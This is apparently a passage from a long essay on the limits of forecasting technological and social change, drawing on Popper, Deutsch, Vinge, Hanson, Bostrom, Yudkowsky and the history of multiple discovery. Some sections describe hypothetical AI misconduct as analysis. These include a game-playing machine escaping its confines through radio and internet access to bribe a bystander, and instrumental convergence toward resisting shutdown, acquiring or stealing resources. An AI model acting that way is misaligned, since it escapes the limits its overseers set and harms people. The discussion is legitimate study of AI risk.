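The physicist David Wolpert later proved a related result, using a question that a predictor must answer incorrectly. A computer is asked whether its answer at noon will be something other than "yes". If it answers "yes" at noon, the correct answer was "no", and if it answers "no", the correct answer was "yes". In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert concluded that the French mathematician Laplace was wrong to think that a sufficiently great intellect could calculate the whole future, even if the universe were a giant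 clock. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), the limit applies even to devices more powerful than any ordinary computer, and even if the universe has only a finite number of possible states. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* extends the limit to people, whether they work alone or in groups, and whatever machines they use.

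These results are less damaging to forecasters than they sound. They rule out a predictor that is right about everything, but a predictor could still be right about every question people care about. For instance, someone forecasting the price of batteries doesn't need to answer trick questions about her own answers.

### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, whereas a prophecy is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. A Times Higher Education review of his 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, describes prophecy as resting on "the inability to imagine future knowledge".

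By this standard, an astronomer who dates an eclipse is predicting, while Thomas Malthus was prophesying when he expected population growth to bring mass starvation. McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* that Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and limiting births. In the book chapter *The Principle of Optimism*, Deutsch adds that it is easy to calculate what each extra person will need, but impossible to know what ideas that person will contribute. Forecasters who count only what they can calculate will therefore tend to be too pessimistic.

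Deutsch's main example is energy. He told the interviewer Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that a forecaster in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be a source of energy. Even a forecaster who had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming might have wrongly expected it to replace fossil fuels by mid-century, and so prevent global warming, without foreseeing an environmental movement that would turn people against it.

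The example shows that one correct piece of information about future technology may not improve a forecast of its effects. But the choice of 1900 favors Deutsch's argument, because in 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change released at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change. A forecaster in 1910 could have known that the energy existed, although nobody knew how to release it until decades later.

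### When people know the problem but not the solution

Popper's argument is strongest against a forecast so detailed that it has to contain the discovery. A less detailed forecast can be about a problem that people have already stated, as powered flight was for about a century before it was achieved.

In 1809 the English engineer George Cayley had good reasons to predict that people would fly, although he did not know that the engine would burn petrol or that the Wright brothers would learn to balance an aeroplane by twisting its wings. Birds had shown that flight was possible. Cayley wrote that the whole problem was to make a surface support a given weight by applying power to the resistance of the air. He understood that a machine could use fixed wings for lift and something else to drive it forward, and that it would need an engine with more power for its weight than muscle.

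Cayley was less successful at predicting the date. He expected air travel to come into general use "soon", and was wrong by more than a century. Being close to the solution did not necessarily help, either. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

Dates are easier to forecast when the missing knowledge is of a familiar kind. In 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would go to the Moon within the decade, in a rocket made partly of alloys that nobody had yet invented. Deutsch uses this as an example of reasonably expecting success without knowing the solutions. Astronauts landed in 1969. But engineers already understood the physics of rockets and orbits, and the government was willing to pay for the rest. In 1970 Congress resolved that the country should conquer cancer by 1976. Money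 helped much less there, because biologists did not yet understand most of what goes wrong in a cancer cell.

Cayley also forecast some of the effects. He thought families and their goods would travel by air more safely than by water, at between 20 and 100 miles an hour. Jets are much faster, but he was right about what people would use aircraft for. Orville Wright was less accurate about war. He wrote in 1917 that he and his brother had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible, because armies could no longer surprise each other. He knew everything about the aeroplane that he needed for this forecast but misjudged what governments would do, which is a different difficulty from the one Popper described.

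### An observer outside the society

Popper's proof is about predicting one's own results, so it may not apply to an outsider. A physics teacher can often predict on Monday what her class will discover by Friday, because she already knows it. Wolpert's results also allow for prediction by an outsider, since a second device may be able to predict what the first cannot.

Nobody is in the teacher's position towards humanity as a whole. Forecasters belong to the society whose discoveries they are trying to predict, so if one of them worked out a future discovery in full, that society would already have made it. MacIntyre noticed that people also cannot predict choices they have not yet made. A forecaster therefore cannot fully predict the decisions of people who will respond to her choices.

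Some forecasters are still outsiders in a limited sense. A British engineer in 1870 could have predicted much of what Japanese engineers would learn over the next thirty years, because British engineers already knew it. This makes technical change easier to forecast in countries that are catching up than in those that are ahead.

### Putting odds on discoveries

Forecasters might be able to predict how many discoveries will be made but not which ones, as a casino owner can predict total winnings but not the result of each bet. Suppose mathematicians have been solving about 2 per cent of the remaining problems on a list each year. If the problems are about equally hard, each has a 33 per cent chance of being solved within twenty years (1 − 0.98²⁰). A forecaster would expect about 17 of fifty such problems to be solved in that time, give or take three or four.

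Deutsch rejects this. In a passage that Zender quotes, he writes that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" if new knowledge will significantly affect it. The mathematical example shows why he might be right. If somebody finds a method that doubles the rate to 4 per cent a year, the expected number of solutions rises from 17 to 28, and nobody could foresee this from the record of past solutions. A longer list would not fix this, because the new method would help with many problems at once.

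This shows that such odds can be badly wrong, but people can hardly avoid using them. According to Deutsch, any disease and even ageing can in principle be cured, because no law of physics forbids it. No law of physics forbade a Moon landing either, yet a sensible person in 1962 would have bet on a Moon landing by 1970 much more readily than on a cure for ageing by then, and that preference is a judgement of probability even if no one attaches a number to it.

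### Patterns that might survive any discovery

Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He wrote that his argument rules out historical predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence the events. In McDonough's example, an economist who knows the state of the economy in detail may be able to predict roughly how a tax cut will affect growth over the next year, but nobody can say on similar grounds that capitalism must give way to socialism.

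The Mises Wire essay disputes this restriction. It suggests that even if most of the future is unknowable, capitalism might be doomed whatever people discover, and somebody might be able to know that. Its author doesn't believe this forecast, but thinks Popper's argument fails to rule it out.

The natural reply is that anyone who expects a trend to continue no matter what people discover is making a claim about every future discovery. Malthus made such a claim about food and was wrong. Still, some patterns in discovery seem fairly dependable. MacIntyre accepted that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. And if several inventors are close to the same invention, as Heilbroner thought they often are, a forecaster does not need to know which of them will succeed.

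Taken far enough, the reply would also make every forecast impossible. Deutsch told Walker that nobody can know which parts of the future new knowledge will affect, and that predictions of the orbit of Mars are correct only if nothing intervenes. A future civilisation might move the planet. Astronomers are still right to calculate its position decades ahead, because it is very unlikely that anybody will learn how to move Mars by then and want to. But that means judging how probable a future discovery is, which Deutsch says nobody can do.

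### Prophets and sceptics

Popper's argument is a problem for people who are sure that a singularity is coming. If superhuman machines require ideas that nobody has had, nobody can know that anyone will have them, let alone when. Vinge came close to this point when he conceded that engineers might never master the software. The argument is weaker if known methods and larger computers would be enough, because the forecast would then be more like Kennedy's than like the Stone Age prediction of the wheel.

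The argument counts equally against people who are sure that machines will never surpass human intelligence, because they claim to know that nobody will ever find the missing ideas. In September 1933 Rutherford, who had helped to measure the energy in atoms thirty years earlier, dismissed the hope of getting useful power from them as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

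MacIntyre realised that someone could use his argument against him. If radically new ideas are unpredictable, nobody can rule out that a genius will one day produce a theory that makes society predictable. He answered that he had never claimed to prove this impossible, but that he could make no sense of the suggestion. By his own account, though, a Stone Age listener could not have made sense of the wheel either, and people later invented it.

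This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. If Popper was right, people have always had a prediction horizon. Vinge's horizon would differ in that people might never understand the ideas of a strongly superhuman mind, even after those ideas had transformed their lives, whereas anybody can understand a wheel once somebody has made one.

Faster research could also bring the ordinary horizon closer. Suppose forecasts become useless after about thirty major discoveries. If people make one discovery a year, the horizon is thirty years away, but if machines make ten a year, it is three years away. The machines would have a horizon too, since Popper's proof applies to any predictor. MacIntyre imagined computers that think, compete and make decisions, and concluded that they would be no better than people at predicting radically new concepts.

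## The case that a transformed society can be foreseen in outline

A forecaster who cannot predict the next discovery may still know something about the society that makes it. Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom both argued this, for quite different reasons, in their 1998 comments on Vinge's essay.

### Fog instead of a wall

Hanson expected a wider variety of minds within a century, including "uploads", people whose brains have been copied into software. He agreed with Vinge that such minds might make the future even harder to foresee. But he thought Vinge was wrong to compare people's understanding of their successors to a goldfish's understanding of people.

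The comparison with goldfish treats intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand another that stands much higher. Hanson thought it mattered more whether a mind has a general language. Computer scientists draw a similar line between a pocket calculator and a general-purpose computer. The calculator can't play chess however long it runs, but an old, slow computer can run any program that a new one can, given enough memory and time. On this view, goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly about anything. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, suggested that a superintelligence might differ from a person as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. The first has about 4,000 times as much memory, but both are general-purpose computers.

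Memory can be a barrier, since a program that needs 16 megabytes will not fit into 4 kilobytes. Hanson answered that individuals can handle only so much complexity but humanity as a whole has no such limit. For example, an aircraft manufacturer builds airliners that no single engineer there fully understands.

This is a good reply to the claim that people could never understand a superhuman society, but it does less to show that we can forecast one. Hanson allowed that the new minds might call for concepts nobody had yet developed, and saw no reason why someone could not explain those concepts to us. But a forecaster today can't use an explanation that arrives in 2060, so Popper's argument still applies. Hanson's most helpful example was the quantum computer. People had learned a lot about it in a few years of serious study. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that such a machine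 could quickly factor large numbers, although nobody had yet built one that could.

Hanson also doubted that gains in intelligence would keep accelerating. Engineers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Average IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century without accelerating, and better software made chip designers more productive without speeding up progress in chips. If growth stays gradual, what economists know about growth remains useful. However, all of Hanson's examples involved people whose brains stayed the same, while Vinge expected brains to change.

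Hanson's strongest complaint was that calling the world after the singularity "unknowable" had stopped people from thinking about it. Many of Vinge's admirers rebuked anyone who tried to analyse that world, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers instead. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a sharp horizon. If so, forecasters can see a little further by working harder, which would be impossible with a sharp horizon.

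The physicist Michael Nielsen, who also took part, pointed out that a useful prediction only has to give some outcomes a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who read the polls could see that he was much more likely to win. The claim that a future is completely unknowable is very strong, because it means that no outcome can be judged more likely than any other.

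### A few values and a few end states

Bostrom objects that if nothing could be known about the aftermath of a singularity, nobody could steer towards a good outcome. This does not show that anything can be known, because the future might be unknowable even if that made steering impossible.

Bostrom also explained how someone might predict the aftermath. People will create or become the first superintelligences, so they can influence what those superintelligences value. With very advanced technology, a superintelligence could make the world fit its values closely. A forecaster could ask what the most influential people will want when the first superintelligence appears. Bostrom thought there might be few plausible answers. Each defines an end state in which matter has been arranged to contain as much as possible of what the superintelligence values. If it values pleasure, the end state contains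 as much pleasure as physics allows. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because once events are on a track towards one of these end states, they follow it to the end.

The hypothesis needs at least five things to be true:

- The builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend.
- The machine keeps those values.
- One superintelligence, or a group that agrees, becomes strong enough to have its way.
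- Its values call for as much as possible of something. A mind that wanted a quiet life would have no use for most of the galaxy.
- The plausible values really are few.

A forecaster who gave each of these an 80 per cent chance, independently of the others, would give all five together only about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Bostrom thought the first would fail only if somebody made a serious mistake. But William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that researchers still have no widely agreed way to ensure that it holds. The third also looks doubtful. If ten superintelligences with different values were about equally strong, they might bargain or fight, and the outcome would not be the best by anyone's values.

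Even a forecaster who knew which value would win might not know what the world would look like. Nobody can say which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, or how it would feel to live there, and Bostrom acknowledged both problems. His proposal is still useful because it identifies what forecasters should study, namely the aims of the people who build the machines and how reliably they can pass those aims on.

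### Predicting the result without the moves

Bostrom was proposing to predict a mind far more intelligent than the person predicting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part in the same exchange, thought this was hopeless. He expected that nothing people take for granted would survive the singularity, not even evolution or game theory. His answer to what life would be like afterwards was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Ten years later he wrote the best-known account of how such predictions can succeed.

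In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. He can do this without knowing where they started, as long as he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

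Chess makes it possible to put numbers on this. Chess federations give players ratings, using a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 400 points below her opponent therefore expects 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09 of a point.

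| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score per game | Expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 1 |

Real games come fairly close to this. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, used about 7.7 million games played between 2016 and 2023. In about 11,000 of them, the players' ratings averaged roughly 2000 and differed by roughly 400, and his figures imply that the weaker player scored about 0.10 per game. The fit is partly due to Milvang's correction of the ratings, which had drifted over the years. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that the stronger player typically scored between 98 and 100 per cent at gaps of 700 to 900 points.

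Neither the player who is 400 points weaker nor the one who is 800 points weaker could predict the winner's moves. Even if one of them could guess each move correctly half the time, she would get all the moves of a forty-move game right only about once in a trillion games (2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion). A larger rating gap makes the result easier to predict but the moves harder. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI theory, makes the same point about chess programs. As they get stronger, people become surer that the program will win and less sure what it will play next.

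Yudkowsky used another thought experiment to show where this knowledge comes from. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), he imagines assigning a probability to each move Garry Kasparov might make in any position. A computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky would assign the same probabilities to the computer's moves as to Kasparov's, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, Kasparov has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed.

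So his belief that Kasparov will win comes from knowing that Kasparov chooses moves in order to win and is good at it, not from guesses about the moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that an observer can expect the win without knowing the moves only because he lacks the computing power to work out every game that might follow.

A reader who commented on the airport essay found this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. The reader argued that if someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, anybody can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This seems right, and it makes the principle more general. The result is predictable because a process keeps correcting its course towards a target, and such a process can be very simple. But a thermostat cannot keep a room warm if someone removes a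 wall, so a forecaster needs some reason to think the process will still reach its target whatever happens.

### Off the chessboard

Yudkowsky claimed to know Kasparov's motives only "within the confines of the chess board". In chess, the player's goal is known, the rules stay the same, and nothing outside the board counts. None of this would hold for a society with superhuman minds.

If a gambler had paid Kasparov to lose, the rating formula would have assigned a high probability to the wrong result. Ratings are also based on many earlier games, but no superintelligence has yet competed with the rest of the world, so a forecaster would have to estimate both its aims and its strength without a track record.

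The rules matter because they limit what a cleverer player can do. A beginner cannot anticipate a chess program's moves, but she knows that they will be legal. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses the simpler game of noughts and crosses, in which a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. That changes if the machine can use its circuits as a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The person is safe only as long as the machine cannot act outside the game.

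His other example is about cooling a house. Someone in the eleventh century would have understood running cold river water over the walls, but a drawing of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them because they lacked the physics behind it. In one way this supports the method, since that person knew that people like to be cool in summer, and could have predicted from that alone that people with far more knowledge would have cool houses.

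Air conditioning helped Phoenix, in the Arizona desert, grow from about 107,000 people in 1950 to 1.6 million in 2020, though nobody invented it for that purpose. Knowing what an agent wants helps a forecaster predict what it will achieve, but is much less help in predicting the side effects. Side effects hardly matter in chess, because the players care only about the result. But they make up much of social change, and if a superintelligence did not care about people, everything that happened to them would be a side effect.

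The principle also works best when one side is much stronger. When two players have equal ratings, the formula gives each an expected score of half a point, so it can't be used to predict the winner. Similarly, if many superintelligences had similar strength and opposing aims, even perfect knowledge of those aims might not be enough to predict the outcome.

### Physical limits, competition and common needs

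Forecasters who cannot rely on a known goal and a closed board must look for other constraints on a superhuman society. The firmest constraints are physical. Nielsen noted that Einstein's theory of relativity, together with the lack of evidence for messages sent back in time, makes it very unlikely that anyone will ever signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without being able to describe it. Nielsen was much less sure that they could find similar limits on political and economic institutions.

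Heat is a limit with more obvious social consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse put humanity's present energy use at about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as that sunlight, the planet would warm by tens of degrees, even without the effect of greenhouse gases. That would take a 5,000-fold increase, or a little over twelve doublings, so a society that doubled its energy use every year would get there in about twelve years. However intelligent that society was, it could not make the heat disappear. Physics would allow it to slow down, move its industry into space, shade the planet or let it overheat, but not to carry on as before.

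Competition between powerful agents may narrow the options further, and Bostrom expected some of their behaviour to be predictable from economic rationality. Economic theory might even fit superintelligences better than it fits people, who often fail to do what is best for them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expects a rational agent to buy resources where they are cheapest, invest where returns are highest and look for a way around any obstacle. But that could include stealing computing power, and most economic forecasts assume that somebody enforces property rights.

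In 1998 the philosopher Max More expected that superintelligences would need money and the cooperation of other people and firms, and so would work mostly at the pace of slower organisations. This is plausible while superintelligences are few and need human labour, but would become less so if they could build their own factories.

Yudkowsky's paper also gives a reason to doubt that less detailed forecasts are always easier. He asks whether machines that improve themselves would set off a runaway increase in intelligence, and compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled about every two minutes. With 0.9994, it would have died away or settled at a steady level. Yudkowsky hopes that people can predict whether a runaway will happen even if they cannot say when. But in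 the reactor, whether it happened depended on a difference of about one part in a thousand. Fermi could predict it because he understood neutrons very well, and nobody understands intelligence that well yet.

Another way to make predictions without knowing a machine's goal is to look for things that would be useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi and one that wants to make park benches would both do better with more energy and materials, and neither could finish the job if somebody switched it off. In a thought experiment on Arbital, people who find a huge alien machine could recognise superconducting cables as a good way to carry power without knowing what the power was for. Bostrom's most specific prediction in 1998 was that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction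 of the speed of light, because nearly any large ambition would benefit from more matter and energy.

This argument also has gaps. The claim about "almost any goal" covers all possible goals, but people will not choose a machine's goals at random. They might choose modest ones, or forbid the machine to acquire resources, and then the prediction depends on whether their precautions work. Someone who knows that a superintelligence will collect energy still doesn't know what it will do with that energy, or whether anyone else will get a share.

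### A society of copied minds

Hanson spent years studying how much detail this kind of reasoning can support. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world run by brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made by scanning the brain and reproducing its connections. Since the model behaves as that person would, engineers do not need to understand how the brain works. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap before other kinds of AI reach human level, that nobody can redesign them much because brains remain poorly understood, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then applies standard results from physics, economics and other sciences to work out the consequences.

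**Wages.** Suppose an emulated accountant costs $2 an hour in hardware and power, and clients pay $50. Anyone with a copy makes $48 an hour, so people run more copies, and the price of accountancy falls towards $2. Hanson concludes that nearly all wages would fall to at most about four times the cost of running an em (an emulated worker), or about $8 an hour in this example. In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called this Malthusian model, in which the number of workers grows until wages barely keep them alive, "the eye of the storm". Malthus's forecast failed for human beings, but a new human worker takes about twenty years to raise, and a computer could copy an em in an afternoon.

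This derivation depends more on copying and competition than on emulation. It would hold for any software that could do a person's job, unless someone limited the number of copies. A single company could limit copies to keep prices high, or governments could agree to limit them. Hanson accepts that strong global regulation could prevent the fall in wages, but thinks the level of surveillance required would be hard to manage.

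Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. If a person takes a tenth of a second to react, such an em takes a ten-thousandth, and in that time light travels 30 kilometres. Two ems must therefore be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable delay, because signals have to travel both ways. Hanson infers that ems would crowd into a few very dense cities. The speed of light is about as safe a premise as a forecaster can have, but the inference also assumes that most ems run about a thousand times faster than human brains and that they often need quick conversations. These assumptions are much less certain.

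**Growth.** Today a firm that buys more machines soon runs short of workers to operate them. In the em economy, factories could produce workers as quickly as any other equipment, so output could double about as fast as a factory can make its own weight in goods, which Hanson estimates would take a few weeks. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year (2¹² = 4,096). As further support, Hanson points out that growth sped up enormously when foragers became farmers and again when farming gave way to industry, though two such changes are a weak basis for predicting a third.

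Fitch writes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. A forecast with such low odds can still be mostly right. If it contains twenty independent claims, each with a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 1,250, but on average fourteen will be. However, Hanson's claims are not independent, because so many of them rest on the assumption that ems come first.

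That assumption now looks wrong. Hanson expected other forms of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. Nobody has emulated a human brain, yet MacAskill and Moorhouse report that by early 2025 AI systems built in other ways were outscoring experts with doctorates on difficult science questions. Hanson's chapters on the love lives, friendships and retirement of ems depend on their being copies of people, so they have little bearing on other kinds of AI. His arguments about wages and signal delays still apply, because they depend on traits that any fast, copyable worker would share. The more general parts of his forecast have therefore lasted better than the detailed ones, although the detail was what made the book unusual.

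Hanson defends attempts to foresee a transformed society by citing people who foresaw the social effects of new technology. His examples include the designers of Xanadu, an early hypertext project he worked on, who anticipated many features of the web. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), thought Hanson overstated his case, partly because nearly all his examples looked only a fairly short way ahead. Hanson claims only that people can see the social effects of disruptive technologies "dimly".

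### Deciding what to prepare for

A rough forecast may be enough to decide what to work on. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They ask which of the resulting society's problems people can usefully prepare for now, without trying to describe that society.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that if technology moved ten times faster, a politician's four-year term would see forty years' worth of change, but people would think and negotiate at much the same speed as before. The paper illustrates this by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that the government would have chosen a much riskier course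 if it had had to decide within 24 hours. The forecast that leaders would have less time to decide requires no knowledge of the new technologies, only the assumption that people remain in charge and remain slow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept the objection that people should work only on making superintelligence safe and leave every other problem to it. They see limited value in searching by hand for new drugs if machines will soon do it far better. They would also mostly put off preparing for advanced nanotechnology and for techniques that reshape people's preferences, since both will probably arrive late, but they would like a few people to develop some expertise even in these areas.

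Other problems cannot be left for a superintelligence to solve, because they will come before one exists. For instance, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and would then also control the more capable systems that came later. New biological weapons and AI that distorts public debate could also appear before superintelligence.

Some problems can only be solved well before they arise. Neither the United States nor China now knows which of them would win a race to superintelligence, so each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and wealth to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, and agree to share. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have this reason to share. The last major international agreement on space has stood for almost sixty years, so new rules about space may also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse would start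 early on the legal status of digital minds for similar reasons.

They admit that their list omits technologies nobody has imagined, which "might be most of them". They think many of the twentieth century's problems were not even close to foreseeable in 1925. They therefore favour preparations that would help with almost any problem, such as training officials to use AI advice, building tools that check arguments, and getting competent and responsible people into powerful positions before events speed up. This applies the reasoning behind instrumental convergence to the forecasters themselves, since good judgement is useful whatever happens.

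Their sorting still depends on predicting the order of events. If nanotechnology were easier than they expect and arrived before a trustworthy superintelligence, it would belong with the problems that cannot wait, and very few people would have prepared for it.

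## What history shows about technology deciding social outcomes

Anyone who forecasts the order in which technologies will arrive, or how they will affect society, relies on some view of how technology has worked in the past. The ideal test of that view would be to rerun history. The technology writer Kevin Kelly points out in *Progression of the Inevitable* that to prove inevitability convincingly, we would have to do this several times, disturb history differently each time, and get the same result.

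Historians cannot rerun history, so they rely on three imperfect substitutes. The closest to a rerun is a comparison of societies that developed separately. If they invented the same things in the same order, that supports the autonomy thesis. If several societies have the same technology, historians can check whether they also have similar social arrangements, as the social-effects thesis implies. And if a society rejected a technology, what happened next shows how much choice its rivals left it. None of these is a proper experiment, because societies borrow from each other, adopt technologies that already suit them, and leave fewer records if they lose.

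### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, oxygen, photography, the planet Neptune, natural selection and the telephone. They thought that some inventions could hardly have failed to appear. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their question: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. According to Barnett and colleagues, Bell's was the fifth entry that day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. They use such cases to argue that people do not control the course of technology.

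Some of the entries on the list are weaker. Gregor Mendel had worked out his laws of heredity by 1865, but they had almost no effect for 35 years, until three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. The list also names Samuel Langley as a claimant to the flying machine, but his full-sized aircraft fell into the Potomac River on both attempts to fly it.

Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, went further in 1961 and proposed that every discovery is in principle a multiple, and that a discovery only one person made needs a special explanation. One of his arguments, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that other scientists later made many of the discoveries Henry Cavendish had left unpublished. He also argued that scientists' worry about priority suggests rivals are often close behind, so many single discoveries may be cases where the winner's announcement made the rivals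 stop. The historian John Hedley Brooke finds this argument fairly plausible. Merton thought a genius did the work of many lesser scientists, but that they would eventually have made the same discoveries.

This is good evidence that no individual is indispensable, but weaker evidence for the autonomy thesis, because nearly everyone on the 1922 list worked in Europe or the United States within a few centuries of each other. They read much the same books, and many hoped to sell to the same customers. If interests and institutions determine what people invent, as constructivists believe, inventors who share them should often invent the same thing.

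The list also leaves out everything that nobody invented. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, acknowledged that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that researchers had barely identified. Researchers know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funding agencies cut the number of teams on a problem to avoid duplication, its solution might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

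A rough calculation shows that many discoveries can be made more than once even when many others are never made. In 1961 Merton reported 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by two or more people. Of these, 179 were twofold and 51 threefold. If the number of people who make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, with an average of m, then the chance of exactly k discoverers is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, and there should be m/3 threefold discoveries for every twofold one. Since 51/179 is about 0.285, m is about 0.85. Nobody would then make e^(−0.85), or 43 per cent, of the possible discoveries.

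In another model, someone eventually makes every discovery, and the Poisson distribution applies only to the other people who make it before they hear the news. There should then be m/2 threefold discoveries for every twofold one, so m is about 0.57. Both models fit these two figures equally well, but in the first, people have missed nearly half of what they could have discovered.

Some inventions also seem to have come long after they became possible, although Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies routinely appear soon after that point. Glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old, but according to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and American companies reinvented it in 1962. There may have been good reasons for these delays, such as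 a lack of customers, but in that case invention depends on customers as well as on earlier inventions. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy thinks people can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major kinds will tend to appear eventually.

### The Aztecs and the Spanish

The Americas are a better test than a group of inventors who read the same journals, because people there had almost no contact with the Old World for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list nine similarities between Spain and the Aztec empire that Hernán Cortés entered in 1519, though some are stronger evidence than others.

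| Claimed parallel | Aztec Mexico | Spain around 1519 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation and terracing | Canals, terraces and raised fields in shallow lakes | Canals and terraces, many from Roman or Muslim times | Strong |
| Street grids around plazas | A fairly regular plan in the capital, but irregular streets in most other towns | Irregular medieval streets in most towns | Weak |
| Zero | A Maya idea; Aztec tribute lists had no need of it | An Indian idea that came through the Arab world | Good, but for the Maya and India |
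| Dyed cotton cloth | Cloth from a local species of cotton | Cloth from Old World cotton | Strong |
| Currency | Cacao beans and cotton cloaks | Coins from royal mints | Fair |
| Monumental stone buildings | Pyramids and temples, without iron tools | Castles and cathedrals | Strong |
| Monarch and hereditary nobles | Nobles chose the ruler from one family | The crown passed by inheritance | Strong |
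| Tax officials | Officials collected tribute from conquered towns | Officials collected taxes for the crown | Strong |
| Standing professional army | Mostly commoners who served for one campaign | Permanent forces were small and fairly new | Weak |

Five of the nine are strong, which is striking for societies that had been separated for so long. Once people farm intensively and produce a surplus, they seem quite likely to end up with rulers, taxes and large buildings.

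Distant civilisations also differed greatly in their technology. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the things that such civilisations developed independently. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but as far as archaeologists know, nobody in the Americas built a cart before Europeans came. Nor did anybody there smelt iron, plough with animals or make gunpowder. Part of the reason is that horses had died out in the Americas about 10,000 years earlier, and the Aztecs had no other tame animal strong enough to pull a cart. A determinist can fairly treat this as a local constraint, but it explains less well why nobody built wheelbarrows, which people can push themselves.

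The Inca empire in the Andes is harder to explain, because its rulers governed perhaps ten million people without money in the usual sense or any writing that scholars have recognised. They relied on roads, storehouses and a large staff of officials, who kept accounts on knotted cords, and people paid their taxes in labour. Barnett and colleagues include both currency and writing in their lists, but a large empire could evidently do without either. Asterisk counts only three or four independent inventions of writing, so most societies that write must have got the idea from another society.

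### Which societies count

The Aztecs were one of hundreds of peoples in the Americas, and one of the most similar to the Spanish. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has collected cases that count against determinism. They include Cahokia, a large town near present-day St Louis with a strong hierarchy and no writing, and the stick charts Pacific navigators used to memorise how to find their way between islands. Determinists often reply that such societies were not really technological civilisations. In *No True Scotland* (2026), Maas finds fault with each of the tests people use to exclude them.

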